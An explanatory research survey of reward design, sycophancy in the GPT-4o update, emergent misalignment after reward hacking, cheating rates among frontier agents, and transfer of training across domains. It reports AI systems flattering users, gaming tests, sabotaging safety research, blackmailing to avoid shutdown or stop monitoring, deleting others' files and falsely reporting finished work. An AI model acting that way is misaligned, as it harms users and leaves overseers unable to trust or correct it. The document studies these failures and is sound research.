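Feedback from real people can cause the same problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

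The clicks were one likely cause among several, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. However, that trial measured success partly by thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, so it shared the weakness of the new reward. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Afterwards, it said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

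### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A policy can also learn to cheat when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. If it can pass a programming task's tests without solving the problem, reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in this way can affect behaviour far beyond programming. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, in documents or in its prompt, and trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible.

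After learning to cheat, the model also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well behaved. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first described it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found it after reinforcement learning, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

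Three measures worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat but, according to the usual explanation, no longer associates cheating with being harmful or disobedient. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts improved the model's behaviour in chat, but the misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent.

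*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour, and the benefit of inoculation prompting, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jose and Stastny gave the model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, told it about ways to cheat, and trained it with GRPO until it cheated almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation prompts misbehaved more on average. Models trained with the prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat, and training on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed also kept misbehaviour low.

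They also tried teaching a model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but misbehaved more after reinforcement learning. Its average misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores only once in 126 times. The documents alone had already raised the blackmail score, but a clear gap remained when the pair excluded that test. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change it.

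Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less consistent. Some open models have learned to cheat on a wide range of programming tasks with almost no misbehaviour beyond the cheating. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The choice of model, the variety of tasks and how the model learns about the cheats may all affect the results.

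Inoculation prompting can work very well against the cheating itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small Qwen models cheated nearly every time when the training prompt included the inoculation instruction and almost never when it was removed. The cheating therefore depends on the prompt, and similar wording might bring it back.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned on examples of bad behaviour can answer standard questions well but misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. Inoculation prompting prevented misbehaviour on standard questions, but prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could still trigger it, even when they meant the opposite. Diluting the bad examples had a similar weakness. When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers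 to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. Most of these experiments trained models to imitate text from other sources. Training on the model's own responses, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the hidden misbehaviour but did not remove it.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested agents based on six leading models that shared a record of their work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. Rejecting a cheat may therefore not stop it from spreading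 if other agents can still read it.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. The Claude and Grok figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

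| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker does not identify the cause of these differences. A low rate could reflect training tasks that are hard to cheat on, or safety training that came later. Rates can also vary greatly within one company, as they do among Google's models.

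Low rates in these scenarios also do not rule out cheating elsewhere. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in its cybersecurity tests without being prompted to. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss some rule-breaking. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated. When asked afterwards, they called their actions wrong less than half the time.

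Serious cases seem to be less common in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete. Like the false booking confirmations, this false report could please a user who didn't check.

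### Automation, approval and weak checks

Rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to flatter, whether the approval comes from a person or another model. Real people's clicks contributed to the GPT-4o update, so automation did not create this incentive. A reward that also measures task success, as CollabLLM's does, can weaken the incentive, but only on tasks where success can be checked.

Cheating on programming tests comes from weak checks, and closing the loopholes removes the reward for it. The false booking confirmations came from both a weak check and the use of user approval as the reward. Users approved of the lie because they could not see the error. A scorer that reads the error message could penalise the lie, but users would still dislike bad news, so the policy might still gain by talking them out of the booking.

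Automation may make targeted manipulation easier to learn. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on them on average. Simulated users often come with a persona or history, which the policy can use to treat them differently. The risk is not unique to simulation, since real users of a chatbot with memory provide such cues too. To measure how much automation adds to the risk, a developer could train one policy on people's ratings and another on a model's ratings of the same conversations.

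One safety advantage of simulation is that training harms no real users. Before releasing the model, a developer can look for manipulation in the simulated conversations, which contain the cues that public benchmarks lack.

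## Transfer to tasks outside the training set

Learning to cheat on programming tasks can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. Developers hope useful behaviour will spread as readily, because nobody can write a reward for every task an assistant will be given. Papers usually call this spread "generalization", but the word covers several different results that each need their own evidence.

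### Four kinds of transfer

An assistant trained on simulated coding conversations can be tested for transfer in several ways. The mildest test uses new coding requests but keeps the simulated user and judge from training. A harder test changes the domain, for example to legal letters. A test can also keep the task and change the judge, by using another model, other criteria or a program that checks the result. Or it can replace the simulated user with an unfamiliar simulator or with people.

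Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. In the Berkeley study, an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator also scored well with simulators it had not trained with, but people did not prefer it to the untrained model. The medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained lost its advantage when the same panel of judges evaluated it without the rubric.

Wu and colleagues argue that CollabLLM's method suits many tasks because it needs no human annotation. If so, a developer could use it to train another assistant for another task, but an assistant trained on code would not necessarily hold better conversations about other subjects. The paper also claims that the trained models themselves are "highly generalizable to other data domains", and supports this with one experiment.

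### CollabLLM on ambiguous questions

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories, with each question labelled ambiguous or clear. They used the version of the model trained on coding conversations with online DPO. In one story, a child goes to the zoo with grandparents and then home for dinner. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous because it could be about leaving the zoo or about the grandparents leaving the child. A response counted as correct if it asked for clarification of an ambiguous question or directly answered a clear one.

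| | Llama-3.1-8B | CollabLLM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the question is ambiguous | 16.26% | 52.84% | 15.44% |
| Answers when the question is clear | 90.40% | 72.32% | 95.60% |
| Asks needlessly when the question is clear | 9.60% | 27.68% | 4.40% |
| Macro accuracy | 53.33% | 62.58% | 55.52% |
| Macro F1 | 53.31% | 55.08% | 56.62% |

Macro accuracy is the average of the first two rows. A model that always answers, always asks, or chooses between the two by coin toss scores 50%. CollabLLM scored just over nine points higher than the original Llama. It asked for clarification on ambiguous questions more than three times as often, but its rate of needless questions also nearly tripled.

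Training that simply made the model readier to ask would have produced some of the extra questions. If Llama had also asked about a random fifth of the questions it would otherwise have answered, it would have matched CollabLLM's 27.7% rate of needless questions but asked about only 33% of the ambiguous questions. CollabLLM asked about 52.8% of them, so its additional questions were not random.

However, a model can become readier to ask without asking at random. It can lower its threshold, so that it asks about questions that seem only slightly unclear. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to detect something from their willingness to report it, offers a rough way to allow for this. It assumes that every question has some apparent ambiguity, that the values for clear and ambiguous questions follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the model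 asks whenever the value passes its threshold. The distance between the two curves measures how well the model tells the questions apart:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(h) - \Phi^{-1}(f)$$

Here $h$ is the share of ambiguous questions on which the model asks for clarification, $f$ is the same share for clear questions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The distance is 0.32 for Llama, 0.66 for CollabLLM and 0.69 for GPT-4o.

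If Llama had kept its distance of 0.32 and lowered its threshold until its rate of needless questions reached 27.7%, it would have asked for clarification on about 39% of the ambiguous questions. By this estimate, greater readiness to ask explains about 23 points of the 37-point rise in that rate, and better discrimination explains the other 14. Greater readiness alone would have raised macro accuracy only to 55.8%, so CollabLLM seems to have become better at recognising ambiguity. But the percentages suggest that the test had only 123 ambiguous questions, too few to measure precisely how much each factor contributed.

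The same calculation shows that the model and GPT-4o tell the questions apart about equally well. GPT-4o has the lower macro accuracy because it rarely asks, so a prompt that encouraged it to ask more might have closed the gap.

GPT-4o's macro F1 is higher than CollabLLM's because F1 takes account of how often a model's questions are needed. For each action, asking or answering, F1 combines how often the model takes the action when it should with how often the action is right when the model takes it. F1 therefore depends on how common ambiguous questions are, while macro accuracy does not. The reported scores imply that about 12% of the test questions were ambiguous. At that rate, in 1,000 test questions, CollabLLM would ask about 307 questions, of which 63 would be needed. Llama would ask about 104, with 20 needed, and GPT-4o about 57, with 19 needed. About one in five questions from CollabLLM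 and Llama is therefore needed, compared with one in three from GPT-4o.

For every 1,000 questions, CollabLLM catches 44 more ambiguous ones than Llama but also produces 159 more needless clarifying questions. That is an improvement if missing an ambiguity does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a needless question. A missed ambiguity can easily do that much harm when a wrong guess means rewriting a report, but is less likely to when the user only wants a fact from a story.

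The training conversations probably encouraged needless clarifying questions. The simulated user was instructed to be vague at first, so asking for clarification usually produced useful information. In a test where most questions are clear, asking is often wasteful. Including more complete requests in training might teach the policy when to answer immediately, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

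The test also did not measure whether asking a question led to a better answer. Any clarifying question about an ambiguous item counted as correct, even if it concerned the wrong detail, and nobody replied to the questions. The comparison also omitted Llama with the proactive prompt, a prompt that had produced part of the gain in the main experiments. Wu and colleagues list a system prompt under which the assistant "always asks for clarification rather than making assumptions", but do not say which models received it in this test. If only CollabLLM did, the prompt could account for some of the difference.

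### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a better-controlled study of transfer between domains. It compares copies of Qwen3-14B-Base trained in different ways on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by GRPO and was rewarded, without a judge, when its final answer matched the reference answer. Another learned to imitate step-by-step solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, filtered to those that reached the right answer. Both methods relied on known answers but not on preference labels.

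| Score, in % | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
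| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies scored similarly in mathematics. On the other tasks, reinforcement learning improved all eight scores, although the gain on IFEval was under one point. Imitation lowered six of them, some drastically. The team found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models, but those models also differed in their data and other respects.

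Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

$$\mathrm{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

For tasks that need little reasoning (the last four rows), the index was 29.3 for reinforcement learning and −41.2 for imitation. The index is easy to misread because relative gains are very large when a model's starting score is near zero. The CoQA score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%, and accounted for nearly 90% of the total for those four tests. Without CoQA, the index for reinforcement learning would be about 5.

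A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index. A third copy, which imitated shorter solutions, improved much less in mathematics and had an index of 741.5 on the other reasoning tasks, almost entirely because of ACPBench. Every method raised the ACPBench score by more than 50 points, so the base model may simply have presented its answers incorrectly. The separate scores are better evidence than the index, and reinforcement learning still does better on them.

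Huan and colleagues attribute the result to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. On mathematics and on other tasks, the model trained by reinforcement learning assigned probabilities closer to the original model's than the model trained by imitation did. This fits the usual argument for online training, but their measurements of internal activations support it less well. On the non-reasoning tasks, the average shift in activations was similar for the two methods, at 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after imitation, although the average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%.

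The study did not include a run with random rewards. Other Qwen models have improved with rewards that contained no information about the right answer, and even votes for wrong answers have helped with unseen problems. Training Qwen3-14B with random rewards would show how much of the improvement outside mathematics depended on learning to solve mathematics problems.

### Rubric rewards in one domain, tests in another

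Several 2026 studies trained a policy with rubrics and then tested it on other tasks. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, used GPT-OSS-120B to write about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered without seeing the source passage. The judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, saw both the passage and the rubric and gave partial credit on each criterion. The judge still relied on human knowledge because people had written the documents, but nobody labelled the answers or checked each criterion by hand.

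After GRPO, the policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on held-out questions from the same collection. It also beat the original Llama on four outside benchmarks: the GSM8K and MATH mathematics tests and two versions of the GPQA science test. These have reference answers, so the gains cannot come from matching the training judge's preferences. Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that general methods carried over, such as justifying each step and respecting constraints, rather than facts from the documents.

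The team's comparison cannot confirm that explanation. They compared the policy with a supervised version on questions from their own collection, but they compared it only with the original model on the outside benchmarks. Practice at writing longer, step-by-step answers might have produced the same gains. The team could have tested whether the rubric's criteria mattered by training a copy for as long on the same questions with one overall score instead of the rubric.

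A smaller study suggests that the reward itself can carry over to a new subject. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the model-written science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* to train a probe on the activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The probe predicts whether a response meets each criterion. Although it was not trained on any medical labels, it scored 0.718 on medical criteria, using a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight and where 1 is perfect. A probe trained on medical labels did better.

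A Qwen3-4B policy trained with the science probe also improved on GPQA-Diamond, from 33.5% to 38.8%, a gain of about ten questions out of 198. If the two results were independent, chance would produce a gap this large roughly a quarter of the time. Both models answered the same questions in four different answer orders, which makes the comparison more precise, but the result is still only suggestive. The training and the test both concern science, so any transfer is between closely related tasks.

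Rubrics with more human input did not clearly transfer better. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy on about 320 prompts, each with about seven criteria prepared by experts, then tested it on IFEval, where programs check whether a response follows instructions about matters such as punctuation. Scores rose or held steady on eight of nine types of instruction, with a best gain of 4.5 percentage points, but the overall change was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). With such a small training set, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

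Even within one subject, a model can improve on one set of criteria and get worse on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria written for each conversation, the same general kind used in training. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate, physician-agreed criteria for whether the response makes the right decision for the user. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both. Accuracy on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, fell from 65.2% to 62.6%.

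When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires the assistant not to bury the referral in text. The paper attributes much of the damage to adding up scores for separate criteria. If a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, one for the correct decision about urgency and three for easy reminders, a response that gives only the reminders earns 75%. The paper proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit only if the response meets all of them and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. Training with these groups raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

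The paper's main results table covers writing, dialogue, medicine and science under the label "cross-domain", but each score comes from a policy trained for that domain. The results show that the method works in several fields, but not that training a model on medicine improves its writing.

Two judge models compared the science policy's answers with those of the untrained model, without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. Whether training appeared to have helped or done harm therefore depended on the choice of judge.

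### Values and conduct

Transfer matters most for safety training, because a developer cannot train a model on every situation in which it might cause harm. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team measured how often a model misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. In most experiments, they fine-tuned a model on example responses, but they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

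The team generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which a language model judged that the assistant had resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to only 15%. Changing the explanations in the responses worked much better. When the team generated the training responses with temporary instructions to reason about ethics, then removed the instructions before training, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

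But training on cases like the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits, which check for misconduct in a wider range of situations. Such training can therefore leave the developer worse off, because it removes the warning sign while leaving much of the problem in place.

Training on ethical advice carried over better. In these examples, the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma, and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour on the three tests about as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling those tests. The resulting model also had the best overall misconduct score on an older version of the audit.

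The change of setting cannot fully explain this success, and the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more. In the last step of data preparation, Claude rewrote each response to match the relevant part of its constitution. When the team left that step out, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%. Claude wrote the prompts and responses, so the examples needed no human annotators, but people at Anthropic had written the constitution that guided them.

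Training on other material very different from the tests also helped. Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvements from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the team added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations and varied the system prompts more. The model had no use for the tools in those conversations, but it improved faster on the tests, in which it acts as an agent. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, which may be why its models behaved less well as agents.

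Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods eliminate reward hacking, and they note that their audits cover a limited set of failures. Anthropic wrote the principles, the training data and the audits, so the audits may share assumptions with the training even when the situations differ. Good results on an outside test would be stronger evidence that the model had learned more than Anthropic's idea of a good answer.

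How a model generalizes its training to new situations also depends on what it learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned them identically. The models ended up with different values, depending on the documents. The same example of good conduct can fit more than one principle, and earlier training influences which one the model learns from it.

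Such success does not appear to be typical. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than the result of one experiment, but it comes from inside the company that reported the successes above.

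The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, and the first and most obvious ones transferred badly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also succeeded after a search. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In both projects, researchers could measure the failure and discard methods that did not transfer. A developer who trains once and checks only familiar cases has less reason to expect transfer.

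### How to test for transfer

To test whether CollabLLM's training transfers to other tasks, researchers could compare several copies of one model. One copy would receive the full training on coding conversations, another would train on the same conversations with a reward for the immediate reply only, and a third would imitate GPT-4o's replies without any further reward. The untrained model would be tested twice, with and without a prompt to ask questions. All copies would otherwise have the same system prompt and length limit. A difference between the first copy and the others could then be attributed to the whole-conversation reward. The published test on Abg-CoQA does not allow this attribution.

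Researchers should choose the new domains before training and report losses as well as gains. The domains should also vary in how similar they are to the training tasks. *RISED* (2026) uses a similar design for agents. It trains a policy in one environment, such as online shopping, and measures the change in performance there and in others, such as databases, household tasks and everyday apps. It then checks whether the policy improves more in environments where a judge applies criteria similar to those in the training environment. If this similarity predicts transfer, developers could choose training tasks that cover criteria missing from their current set.

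A single macro accuracy cannot separate better judgement about when to ask clarifying questions from a greater willingness to ask them. To separate the two, researchers could vary the prompt to make each copy of the model more or less willing to ask, record the useful and needless questions at each setting, and compare copies at the same rate of needless questions. Someone would also have to answer the questions so that the test could measure whether the final answer improved.

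The judges should include models not used in training, from more than one company, and should score the responses both with and without the rubric. Where a program or a reference answer can be used to check a response, that result should take priority over the judges' scores. If the judges disagree as sharply as they did about the science policy, people who know the subject would need to read the responses, because averaging the scores would hide the disagreement.

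People should also use the assistants for their own tasks, including some requests that need no clarification. Each person should complete whole conversations without knowing which assistant they are using. The evaluation should measure the finished work and the time it took as well as satisfaction, because a flattering assistant can raise satisfaction without improving the work or saving time.

Small benchmarks cannot reliably detect modest effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, a test needs about 1,570 independent answers per model. Giving every model the same questions reduces that number, but it does not reduce the variation between training runs. Several of the runs described in earlier sections gave different results when researchers repeated them, so each kind of training would need more than one trained model.
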